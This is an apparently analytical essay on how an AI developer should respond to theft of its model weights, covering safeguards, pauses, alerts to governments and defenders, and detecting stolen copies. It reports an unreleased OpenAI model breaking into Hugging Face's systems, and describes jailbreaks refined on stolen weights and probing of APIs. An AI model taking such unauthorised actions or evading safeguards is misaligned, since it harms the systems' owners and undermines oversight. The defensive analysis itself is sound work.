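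### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available models and tools. Google gives the common argument that if similarly capable models are public and have few safeguards, releasing another probably adds little marginal risk. The same argument applied to a theft would be that filtering a model achieves little once hostile people can run it unfiltered.

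The strength of this argument depends on how many of the people whom the filters would stop can use another copy instead. Suppose that N people a year seek dangerous help from the service and the filters stop a fraction f of them. If a fraction q of those can get the same help from an unfiltered copy, the filters keep the help from this many people:

N × f × (1 − q)

Filters that stop 95% of 1,000 such people keep dangerous help from 950 of them. That number barely changes if one state steals the model and keeps it secret, because q is close to zero for everyone else. The filters therefore still matter in this case, and relaxing them would give criminals an ability that the theft did not.

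It is much stronger after a public leak. If 40% of the people the filters stop can get access to a copy at first, the filters still keep the help from 570 people. Once other companies or criminals sell cheap access to unfiltered copies, q might reach 95%, and that number would fall to about 48. The people who still lack access would probably be the least skilled, who in biology would often gain the most from a model's help.

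A safeguard with only minor drawbacks can be worth keeping after a public leak, even if its benefit is small. Anthropic's newer classifiers, for example, interrupt few users and cost little to run. Restricting a model to a few approved customers has a much larger drawback, because it also keeps the model from people who could use it for defence. That restriction is worth reconsidering once the weights are public, at least for abilities that attackers can get elsewhere.

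The argument that relaxing safeguards rewards theft also applies to some thieves more than others. An intelligence service that wants a private copy for spying has little reason to care what filters the developer's customers face. But if an insider posts the weights because they object to the restrictions, lifting those restrictions gives the insider what they wanted, and others may copy the method. Avoiding such a reward is therefore a stronger reason to keep safeguards after a public leak, when the safeguards also achieve least.

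A company that counts its own stolen model as part of the existing risk lowers the standard it must meet each time its security fails. Current policies do not clearly rule this out. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks that "other AI systems" unavoidably pose, and a stolen copy of Claude would hardly count as another system. One of Google's examples specifies a publicly deployed model from another company, which would exclude both a secret copy and a leaked Google model. Google's more general wording is looser.

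OpenAI would consider adjusting its safeguards if it could rigorously confirm that another developer had released a dangerous model without comparable protections. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's. This rule covers other developers' releases and does not mention thieves. If it were applied to a theft, almost any filter would meet the requirement for stronger safeguards, because a thief has none. The limit on overall risk would still block most changes after a secret theft. OpenAI would also have to explain the change publicly, so a company that wanted to keep the theft quiet could not honestly use it as a reason for weaker safeguards.

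The argument for relaxing safeguards also gets stronger over time, with or without a theft. OpenAI predicts in a cybersecurity plan that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. When an open-weight model of equal ability appears, q rises for everyone. The developer should then compare its service with that model, which anyone can inspect, instead of guessing how far the stolen copy has spread.

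### Keeping the stolen model in service

Whether to keep serving the model depends on how much the service adds to the danger and what customers would lose without it. Hospitals, software companies and security teams may rely on the model, and the security teams may need it more than usual because of the theft. But the thief can practice attacks on the stolen copy and then use them against the service.

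A partial restriction will often be enough. OpenAI says its safety advisers will try to recommend actions that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible, which is sensible here. If new tests show that the filters fail on virology but work in other fields, the developer can block advanced virology and leave the rest of the service running. Full withdrawal makes more sense if the filters fail across several dangerous fields, or if the thief is hijacking customers' agents faster than the developer can stop it. The case for withdrawal is stronger if customers could move to an unrelated model.

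The developer could use a temporary safety case to approve continued service for a short period, such as 30 days. The developer would limit the safety case to the hosted service, state that it offers no assurance about the stolen copy, and list events that would end the approval early, such as a universal jailbreak in the wild or the sale of a copy to criminals. Without a deadline for reviewing the evidence again, the service may continue simply because nobody has decided to stop it.

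An unreleased model needs different treatment because nobody depends on it yet and the developer may not have finished its filters or tests. After a secret theft, releasing the model would still give millions of people new abilities, so the developer should apply its normal release standards in full. Giving selected defenders access is a separate, more limited choice.

### Delaying a successor

A theft is evidence about the security of every model on similar systems, including the developer's next model. Suppose that before the theft the developer saw a 90% chance that its security was strong, with a 1% risk of theft per year, and a 10% chance that it was weak, with a 20% risk per year. Its overall estimate of the risk of theft that year was 2.9%. After a theft, the probability that security was weak rises from 10% to about 69%, by Bayes' rule. If the developer changes nothing, the risk of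 another theft in the following year is about 14%.

This is a reason to delay training a stronger successor as well as releasing it, because an intruder can steal a checkpoint long before customers see the model. It applies even if the successor shares no weights with the stolen model. If the successor starts from the stolen weights, the developer has a further reason to delay its release, since the thief may already know many of its weaknesses. Shared training methods are a weaker reason to delay. If the thief has copied them too, waiting will not get them back, and the delay helps only by giving the developer time to improve security.

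Existing policies support such a delay without clearly requiring it. OpenAI demands a high standard of security while it develops any model with High capability, and a theft casts doubt on whether it has met that standard. Google recommends security levels from a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels are meant to stop stronger attackers. For most forms of misuse, it recommends an enhanced version of level 2. A leading intelligence service could defeat that level even if Google had carried out every measure correctly. Google could therefore have its weights stolen while formally meeting its recommendation, and its policy does not say whether work on the next model should then continue.

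OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that a company can pause work for security reasons. In July, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, another unreleased model. A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, which included better encryption and protection of the weights. On 23 October, it published *Securing our frontier model training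 environment*, which describes offline training environments, tests in which OpenAI's strongest models attacked them, and the return to frontier training.

OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models, not responding to a theft, but its measures resemble those a developer would need after one. The developer could stop work on any system that does not meet the new security standard and continue on those that do. Before storing a stronger checkpoint, it could close the route the intruder used and have outside testers try to steal a harmless file of the same size. If the testers succeeded, that would show the developer is not ready, though their failure would not prove that a state would also fail.

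### Slowing down or racing

A theft can also look like a reason to speed up, because if a rival company or state has the model, the developer has lost much of its lead, and a pause might let the thief move ahead. Anthropic makes a broader form of this argument to explain why it will not promise to meet its strictest recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

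This argument applies only if the thief is trying to build better models. A ransomware gang is not trying to do that, so the developer has no lead to regain from it. A public leak may help every competitor at once, but mostly by giving them a model to study and use. Their next models will still depend heavily on their own researchers and chips.

If a rival developer has the stolen weights, the developer that lost them can regain its lead by training a better model, but only if that model isn't stolen too. A second theft would give the thief the results of another training run that the developer paid for. Spending a few weeks or months on security first is usually better than starting sooner on the same vulnerable systems.

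The case for racing is strongest when the stolen model can do much of the work of AI research. Google recommends RAND's security level 4 for a model that could replace any team of its AI researchers at a similar cost. It warns that someone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly develop far more dangerous capabilities. For models that only speed up research, it recommends level 3, partly because it expects much of the speedup to come from how a company combines several models with its working methods. A thief with only the weights would miss some of that speedup.

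How long the developer can safely pause therefore depends heavily on the thief's supply of chips. If the thief would need months to train a better model, the developer has time to repair its security first. A state with 100,000 chips could finish a run on the scale of GPT-5 in weeks, so a long pause could be risky. But such a state would also gain most from a second theft, so the developer should still pause, and put more people on security to keep the pause short.

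Under Anthropic's policy, a theft could instead end the company's obligation to slow down. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a competitor stole the model, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that its lead was gone, and the promise would lapse just after its security had failed.

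## Warning other developers, governments and defenders

The developer can't update a hospital's computers or search another company's data centre, so protection against the stolen copy depends mostly on people outside the developer. They can do little until the developer tells them what it has lost and what it wants them to do.

### Who needs to know

| Recipient | What it can do | What it needs from the developer |
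|---|---|---|
| Other AI developers | Search their own systems for the same intruder | Addresses, accounts and tools the intruder used, and the way in |
| Cloud companies and chip suppliers | Look for customers who may be running the model | Its size, the chips it needs, its file names |
| Model hubs | Prepare to block uploads | File identifiers, and someone who can confirm a match at any hour |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Work out who has the model and how they may use it; seize machines | Nearly everything, including suspects |
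| Software makers | Fix flaws that the model can find | The flaws in their own products |
| Hospitals, banks, utilities | Install updates sooner, watch their networks more closely | A plain account of the danger and a short list of urgent tasks |
| Biosecurity bodies and DNA makers | Check orders and customers more strictly | The fields in which the model gives real help, without protocols |
| Customers who run agents on the hosted model | Limit what the agents may do unsupervised | The kinds of hijacking to expect |

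Other developers should be among the first to hear about the theft, even though they are competitors. An intruder who got in through a contractor or shared software may have used the same route into their systems, and may still be there. They can start searching as soon as they have a list of the network addresses and account names the intruder used, without knowing what the stolen model can do.

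If the thief rents chips, cloud companies can look for new customers who suddenly take enough memory to run the stolen model, and for hijacked accounts doing the same. This search will miss a state that uses its own data centres. Chip suppliers can check recent orders and resellers, but they usually can't see what a buyer runs.

The biosecurity row covers public health agencies and companies that make DNA to order, many of which check orders for dangerous sequences. For a few months, these companies could send more borderline orders to a human reviewer. This would delay orders from some honest laboratories, so the developer should ask for it only if its tests show that the model helps in biology.

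### A model alert

The alert below is for an imaginary developer whose model, Heron 3, has been stolen. The middle column could go to thousands of organisations, but the right-hand column should go only to named people who need it.

| Item | Wide version | Restricted version only |
|---|---|---|
| What was stolen | Heron 3, on sale since January, with the software needed to run it | The exact checkpoint; whether a version without refusals is also missing |
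| Dates | Intruders copied it between 2 and 4 March. We confirmed this on 9 March | Exact times and machines |
| Confidence | High that the copy works; low about who has it | Suspects and the evidence for each |
| Worst-case abilities | Without its refusals, it can find flaws in common software and attack weakly defended networks | Test scores, unfixed flaws, the biology topics where it helps most |
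| Signs of intrusion | The intruders used a contractor's login. Check contractor accounts from 1 February | Network addresses, account names, traces of the intruders' tools |
| Recognising the model | Report any service that offers Heron 3 without our approval | Test questions, expected answers, extracts from the file |
| Requested actions | Install the listed updates within 48 hours; review contractor access | Preserve the listed logs; call before blocking the listed accounts |
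| Still unknown | Whether anyone else has a copy; biology tests are unfinished | Open lines of inquiry |
| Sharing limits | Share with anyone who defends computer systems; do not post publicly | Named recipients only; no forwarding |
| Next update | 11 March, 14:00 UTC, even if nothing has changed | Daily call |

Security teams already mark sharing limits with the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). TLP:RED restricts a message to the people who receive it, AMBER to their organisations and the clients who need it, and GREEN to the wider security community. Anyone may share a message marked CLEAR. The wide version of the Heron alert would be GREEN at first and CLEAR once the theft is public.

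A warning needs to state the developer's confidence in each claim separately, because the developer may be certain of one and guessing about another. A reader who sees only "high confidence" may assume that it also covers the thief's identity.

The test questions are restricted because a thief who knows them could train the model to answer differently. The unfixed flaws are restricted because attackers could exploit them, and each software maker should see only the flaws in its own software.

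The alert should also tell recipients what to send back. The American Hospital Association's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists the details US agencies want in reports about a Chinese hacking group, including the date, time and place, the type of activity, the equipment, the number of people affected and a contact person. A developer could use the same list and also ask why the recipient suspects the stolen model was involved. Without that question, it may receive many reports of ordinary break-ins that it can't connect to the theft.

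### Reaching other developers

The Frontier Model Forum has the most developed channel for sharing information between AI companies. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share certain safety information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers flaws in models and safeguards, threats, and dangerous capabilities. Threats include unauthorised access to models, so the agreement would cover most of the Heron alert.

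The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security weaknesses, under arrangements meant to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company said they would also share information about Chinese industrial espionage through the Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

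Many companies that would need a theft warning aren't members of the Forum, including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, France's Mistral and every Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring how to share with governments. Members may use what they receive only for the safety and security purposes listed in the Forum's agreement. These clearly include checking their own systems for an intruder, but a member would have to ask permission to warn its cloud customers. The developer should therefore use the Forum to warn its members and keep its own list of telephone contacts for everyone else.

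### Reaching governments

The United States has no single office for reports of stolen models. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, describes how agencies divided AI security work in June 2026. The FBI leads federal investigations of computer intrusions. CISA advises critical infrastructure and can order civilian federal agencies to act. The National Security Agency (NSA) has some of the government's strongest hacking expertise and an AI Security Center. CAISI tests what models can do, including in cybersecurity and biology.

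After a theft, the developer should call the FBI and NSA first and give them the restricted alert. CISA can then distribute the wide version of the alert, and CAISI can check the developer's estimate of the danger. The developer shouldn't assume that one agency will tell the others.

Some of these agencies may struggle to respond. Horizon reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, and that CAISI's future role was uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a body that can receive reports may lack the capacity to act on them. A developer could reduce this risk by calling the largest hospital and utility groups itself.

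The NSA channel has the clearest official backing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed several departments to form partnerships with willing AI companies through the NSA's centre. These partnerships can include exchanging threat intelligence, vetting staff and giving the kind of technical help that defence contractors receive. Because they are voluntary, a company should join before it needs help, so that the people on both sides already know each other and have a secure way to talk.

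A June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also created a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported the launch of a group with a similar purpose in July. The clearinghouse would be a sensible place to send flaws that the stolen model can find, but less useful for tracing the model.

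The same order asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If the stolen model went through that scheme, officials may already know its hacking abilities.

In October 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton leads it, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). By mid-October, it had adopted its charter (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), and its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around February 2027.

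Nothing reported so far gives the task force the job of receiving or distributing warnings about stolen models. In November it discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). That would help after a theft, because such reports may be the first evidence that someone is using the stolen model. But Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no visible role for CISA, which would normally pass warnings to those operators. Developers should first call the agencies that can act, then inform the task force, since it has asked for incident reports.

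Legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, that the act was due to expire in December. If it lapses, company lawyers may want to review every list of addresses before the company shares it, which could take days. Signing agreements in advance would avoid much of that delay.

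In Britain, the developer should call the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which responds to serious attacks and can warn organisations such as hospitals and utilities. It should also call the AI Security Institute, which can judge how much the stolen model adds to what attackers already have. The institute's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with its US counterpart, CAISI, shows that the two governments can test a model together.

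The EU AI Office supervises developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a theft of weights. Five days is too long to wait before warning defenders. National cyber response teams exchange technical warnings across the EU and are better placed than the AI Office to reach hospitals and companies quickly, so the developer should alert them directly.

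### A joint warning from September 2026

The closest recent precedent for a government alert is the US advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI jointly issued on 8 September 2026 about Chinese companies that distilled American models. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists it as AA26-251A, marked TLP:CLEAR.

Much of the warning's format would also work for reporting a theft of model weights. The agencies named six companies, listed the models each had targeted and described their methods using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Security teams familiar with the catalogue can look up each method instead of having to interpret a new description. Defense One (2026) lists the three steps the agencies recommended to developers: detect and limit the activity, change how models respond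 to it, and share intelligence across organisations.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies didn't say who should organise the sharing or what legal protection companies would get. A theft alert should therefore name a contact person and give a telephone number.

The advisory also included a recommendation that would have been better in a restricted version. It advised developers to secretly lower the quality of answers to accounts they suspected of distillation, because an account holder who knew would find a way around it. The advisory was public, so the suspects could read this too. SecureWorld adds that honest customers who are heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers.

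The joint warning's timing would be far too slow for stolen weights. The agencies traced the activity back to at least late 2024, and Lawfare notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each disclosed such attacks in February 2026, about seven months before the warning. MiniMax, one of the named companies, had redirected its efforts to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The long wait allowed the agencies to publish detailed findings about specific companies, which can support sanctions or lawsuits. After a theft, they could issue a short warning first and publish the attribution months later.

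WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water companies, took only two days to pass the advisory on. Its note said that the recommendations were mainly for AI developers and that water companies could ask their AI suppliers about account abuse. A theft alert would likewise need to explain what it means for each industry. Water companies will want to know which control systems to check, and most won't have anyone who can interpret a benchmark score.

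Only American agencies issued the September document, but wider warnings are possible. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists seven agencies from five countries as partners, including the NCSC. Agreeing on wording takes time, so one country's agencies might issue a brief national alert first and add the other names to a later version.

### What FireEye did with its stolen tools

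FireEye was an American security company that clients hired to test their defences by attacking them. On 8 December 2020 it announced that a sophisticated attacker, probably working for a state, had stolen the tools it used for those tests. The tools ranged from simple scripts to complete frameworks for controlling hacked machines. FireEye didn't know whether the thief would use or publish them.

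Along with the announcement, FireEye published more than 300 detection rules, which other companies could load into their existing security products. The rules detected the tools' files or their network traffic. FireEye also listed 16 known software flaws that the tools exploited, so that defenders would know which updates to install first. None of the tools relied on a flaw still unknown to software makers. CISA passed on the warning the same day.

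The rules helped defenders but were of little use to attackers, because each rule contained only a few distinctive features of a tool, enough to recognise it but not to rebuild it. The thief could read the rules and alter the tools to avoid detection, but that took work, and anyone who bought or copied the original versions would still be easy to detect.

FireEye kept investigating after it announced the theft, and five days later it revealed that the intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management product made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations, including several US government departments, had installed the update. Investigating one theft had uncovered a much larger spying campaign. This is a good reason for a model developer to share how intruders got in before it has finished investigating.

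No large campaign using FireEye's stolen tools has become public. The rules may have worked, or the thief, who already had excellent tools, may have had little use for FireEye's. The updates were slower than the rules. Shortly after the announcement, the security company Qualys counted about 7.5 million cases of the listed flaws on its customers' machines, almost all in Microsoft products.

A model developer can copy FireEye's speed and its list of urgent updates, but it can't write equivalent detection rules. Such rules can recognize a stolen tool until someone changes it, but a stolen model can write different code for every attack, so rules that catch one program may miss the next. The developer could still publish patterns it sees repeatedly in tests, such as the order in which the model explores a new network. These patterns would be weak evidence that an attacker is using the stolen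 model, because other models may behave the same way. Defenders will mostly have to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows network file sharing, letting an attacker run code on another machine without a password or any action by its user. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the NSA. The *Washington Post* later reported that the agency warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

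| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry starts to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya, another destructive attack, uses the same exploit | 105 |

WannaCry encrypted the files on each computer and demanded a ransom. It then used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines, so one unpatched computer could infect many more. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed the outbreak on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before running. Most new copies stopped once they could reach that address.

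In England, the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments. The health service's technology body had told trusts in March and April to install the fix, but many hadn't. Most infected computers worldwide ran Windows 7, for which the fix had been free since March. Users of Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, got a free fix only after the attack had started.

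The warning to Microsoft was still valuable. Without it, EternalBlue would have become public while every version of Windows was vulnerable, and WannaCry could have spread much further. However, people deciding in March whether to interrupt a hospital's work for the update knew that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but not that a thief already had a working exploit. Telling them might have persuaded some to install it sooner, though others failed to act even after the exploit was public.

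Work on a theft alert should therefore continue until people have installed the updates. Two months is enough time for a well-run company, but some hospitals have scanners that work only with old software, and shutting one down means cancelling patients' appointments. Hospitals may need to take those scanners off the main network until they can be updated. Governments can help with money and technicians as well as warnings. NotPetya also shows why updating isn't enough, since it stole passwords from infected machines and used them to spread to computers that already had the fix.

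### Giving defenders a head start

Unlike the NSA's tool, a stolen model can produce many new exploits, so no single update will stop it. But the developer still has the same model, and can use it to search widely used software for flaws, report them and help the makers fix them. The thief would have found many of the same flaws.

The benefit depends on how many people install the fixes. Suppose the thief's copy finds a fraction q of the serious flaws in a product, the defenders find a fraction p, and a fraction u of machines have the fixes. If the two searches are independent, the share of the product's serious flaws that the thief can use against an average machine is

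q × (1 − p × u)

If defenders don't search for flaws, a thief who finds 60% of them can use all of those. If defenders find 80% and every machine has the fixes, the thief can use only 12%. If half the machines have the fixes, the figure is 36%. In practice, defenders should do somewhat better than these figures, because two copies of one model will tend to find the same flaws. They will do worse if the thief searches for longer or has improved the model.

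Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, was an attempt to warn defenders before a dangerous model spread. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits to use the model. Government warnings accompanied the project. Horizon reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model.

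Glasswing started with a lead over attackers, but a developer responding to theft may be behind them. The developer could still save weeks by copying the project's signed agreements, list of important software, and contacts at each software maker who know what to do with a serious report. It should give access first to organisations that maintain widely used software, since one fix there can protect millions of machines. It should keep hosting the model itself, because sending the weights to 40 companies would create more places to steal them from.

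Mythos Preview shows how access controls can fail, since outsiders used the model without permission and the June order on foreign nationals took away the EU cybersecurity agency's access. A similar order after a theft would leave European defenders without the model while the thief continued to use it. Governments could prevent this by exempting named defenders in allied countries in advance.

Software makers should also release fixes carefully, because attackers can use a fix to build an attack, as the Firefox tests with GLM-5.3 showed. If a fix for a shared component reaches one product weeks before another, users of the second product are exposed. The clearinghouse could help makers release related fixes on the same day.

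Defenders also need a model they can use during an attack. Hugging Face learned this while investigating the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's unreleased model. The attacker had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend, moving between clusters of machines and collecting credentials. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how Hugging Face gave AI agents a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents took hours, instead of the usual days, to work out the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

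Hugging Face first tried frontier models hosted by other companies. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model tested and ready before an incident. It says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

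After a theft, the developer may tighten its filters and suspend exemptions for trusted customers, which could lock out incident responders just as attacks increase. The developer should check responders' accounts first, by telephone if necessary, and restore them within hours. It could also run a separate service for verified responders, with looser filters for reading attack logs and the usual filters for writing new attacks.

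Even with such a service, responders may prefer to keep their logs on their own systems, because the logs can contain passwords and the developer has just had a break-in. Large companies can run an open-weight model themselves, as Hugging Face did. A small hospital can't afford the chips or the staff, so a security company or an industry group could run one model for many members, keeping each member's data separate. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job, which makes it more useful here than a stronger model that refuses to do it.

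### How much to say, and when

Investigators often have good reasons to ask for silence. If the thief doesn't know anyone has noticed, police may be able to watch a server, identify the people using it and seize the copy before it spreads. A warning could make the thief move the copy or destroy evidence. A delay can also give the victim time to prepare fixes, as it did for F5.

Delaying the warning helps most in the first days, when there may be only one copy of the weights and investigators know where it is. It helps much less when they have no lead, because the thief can use the model throughout the delay and defenders lose time to prepare. An agency that wants a delay should therefore say what it expects to do and by when. The developer could agree to hold the wide alert for 72 hours, and send it sooner if the model is used in an attack or offered for sale. Other developers and a few essential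 software makers should still get the restricted alert, unless one of them is a suspect.

The more people receive the restricted alert, the more likely it is to leak. If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 recipients and about 92% with 500. When the alert goes to hundreds of people, the developer should write it on the assumption that the thief will read it. The developer should also avoid sending the first messages through email that the intruder may be able to read. The SolarWinds intruders had access to government email accounts, and a state that steals a model may have similar access. Telephone calls and meetings are slower but safer for the first 20 people.

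A public warning can also help a criminal sell the model. Buyers worry about fakes, and an official statement confirms that a real copy exists. The developer can reduce this risk by not commenting publicly on particular sellers or samples, while telling police privately which ones are real. The risk of helping a seller is a weaker reason for silence than a planned seizure, because a seller can prove the copy is real by letting buyers try it.

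The dangerous detail in a warning is easier to control than its timing. A power company can act on "update these remote-access systems by Friday" without seeing the exploit. A DNA synthesis company can apply stricter checks to a group of viruses without seeing the model's output about them. Before sending an alert, the developer could ask someone outside the investigation to remove every detail that no recipient needs in order to act. Some cases will remain difficult, because naming a virus family shows malicious readers where the model is most useful. In those cases the developer should say only that biology is affected in the widely shared alert, and give screening companies the name by telephone.

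## Recognising the stolen model in API traffic and behind other services

After the warnings go out, people will send the developer reports of odd accounts and suspicious websites, and it has to work out which of them involve the stolen model. It can also look for the thief among the customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to the hosted model, and look for the copy on other services, where the thief may be running it for paying users. The developer has logs of its API traffic, but it can usually learn about an outside service only by sending it questions and studying the answers.

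### Signs in the developer's own traffic

| Pattern | How a thief might cause it | What else might cause it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works almost at once, with no earlier failures from that account | Rehearsal on the stolen copy | The attacker bought it, read about it, or developed it through other accounts or on an open-weight model | Try it on the stolen checkpoint, the current version and other companies' models |
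| The same short prompts sent many times, or prompts that test how the service formats and splits text | Checking that a private copy runs correctly, or repairing a missing part | Researchers auditing the service, customers comparing cloud platforms, companies distilling the model | Ask the customer, and look for links to the intruder |
| A known hostile group that suddenly stops using the service | The group has its own copy | A ban, new accounts, a cheaper model elsewhere, an arrest | Look for the group's habits under new accounts, and ask other developers whether it has moved to them |

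A polished jailbreak is the strongest evidence that an attacker has the stolen checkpoint when the developer never released it. If the jailbreak works much better on that checkpoint than on any public version, it probably comes from someone who has the weights. If the developer did release the checkpoint, the attacker could have refined the jailbreak on the live service instead. Old logs may show this, because an automated search for jailbreaks there sets off many alarms.

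Queries that compare a private copy with the original are much harder to spot. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test customers can use to check whether an API serves the model it advertises. The test needs about 250 short answers and costs less than $1. A thief could run the same test on the developer's API to check a private copy, and the 250 requests would go unnoticed among the 10 million exchanges a large service might handle in a day. The same requests could also come from an honest customer using the test for its intended purpose.

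The developer can easily see when a hostile group stops using its API, but it is hard to tell why. Suppose the developer tracks 50 hostile groups, and 10% of them go quiet in an ordinary month. If one group leaves because it has the stolen model, about five others will leave that month for unrelated reasons, so each departure has only a one-in-six chance of being due to the theft. Several groups leaving in the same week without an obvious cause would be more worrying, because someone might have started selling them the stolen model.

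Because these signals are so weak, it makes sense to start with accounts that share a network address, payment card or contact details with the intruder. A few repeated prompts from an account that paid with the intruder's card are much stronger evidence than the same prompts from a university.

### How Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns

Anthropic has traced hostile customers who were distilling its models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. The joint American warning that September was also about distillation.

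| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic observed | How it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Accounts with identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing | Details attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts, of several types, using different routes to the model | Request details matched the public profiles of senior staff |
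| MiniMax | More than 13 million | A campaign still under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training | Request details and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a business customer. Anthropic found the campaigns by examining activity across accounts. In its example, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people behaving the same way on their platforms.

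Linking accounts and sharing information with other companies would also work against a thief who uses several accounts. Looking for huge volumes of similar requests would not, because a thief already has the weights and doesn't need millions of answers. If a thief sends 250 requests from one account, the developer has no other accounts to link it to.

Resellers make the search harder. Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent accounts that sell access to Claude and replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A hostile group that seems to have left may therefore still be sending requests through a reseller.

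Anthropic said it was highly confident in its identifications but did not publish the logs behind them. It also had an interest in the conclusion, since it used the campaigns in its post to argue for controls on chip exports. The American agencies later named MiniMax as well, which gives the identifications some support, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data. After a theft, a developer that wants other governments to act on its accusations should let an outside investigator see the evidence.

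### Outside services that misstate their model

A thief who sells access to the stolen model would be competing with many existing unofficial services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the study came out.

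The researchers then examined 24 endpoints (each a model offered by a particular service) at three of these companies. They sent each endpoint a standard set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed the identity check, and another three matched the right model but gave answers that differed unusually from that model's. Many of the endpoints that failed seemed to be serving cheap substitutes. For example, the model one service offered as GPT-4o-mini behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

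A service's advertising is a poor guide to which model it runs, and someone who has the stolen model may sell it under an invented name. So the developer has to test services that don't mention its model as well as those that do.

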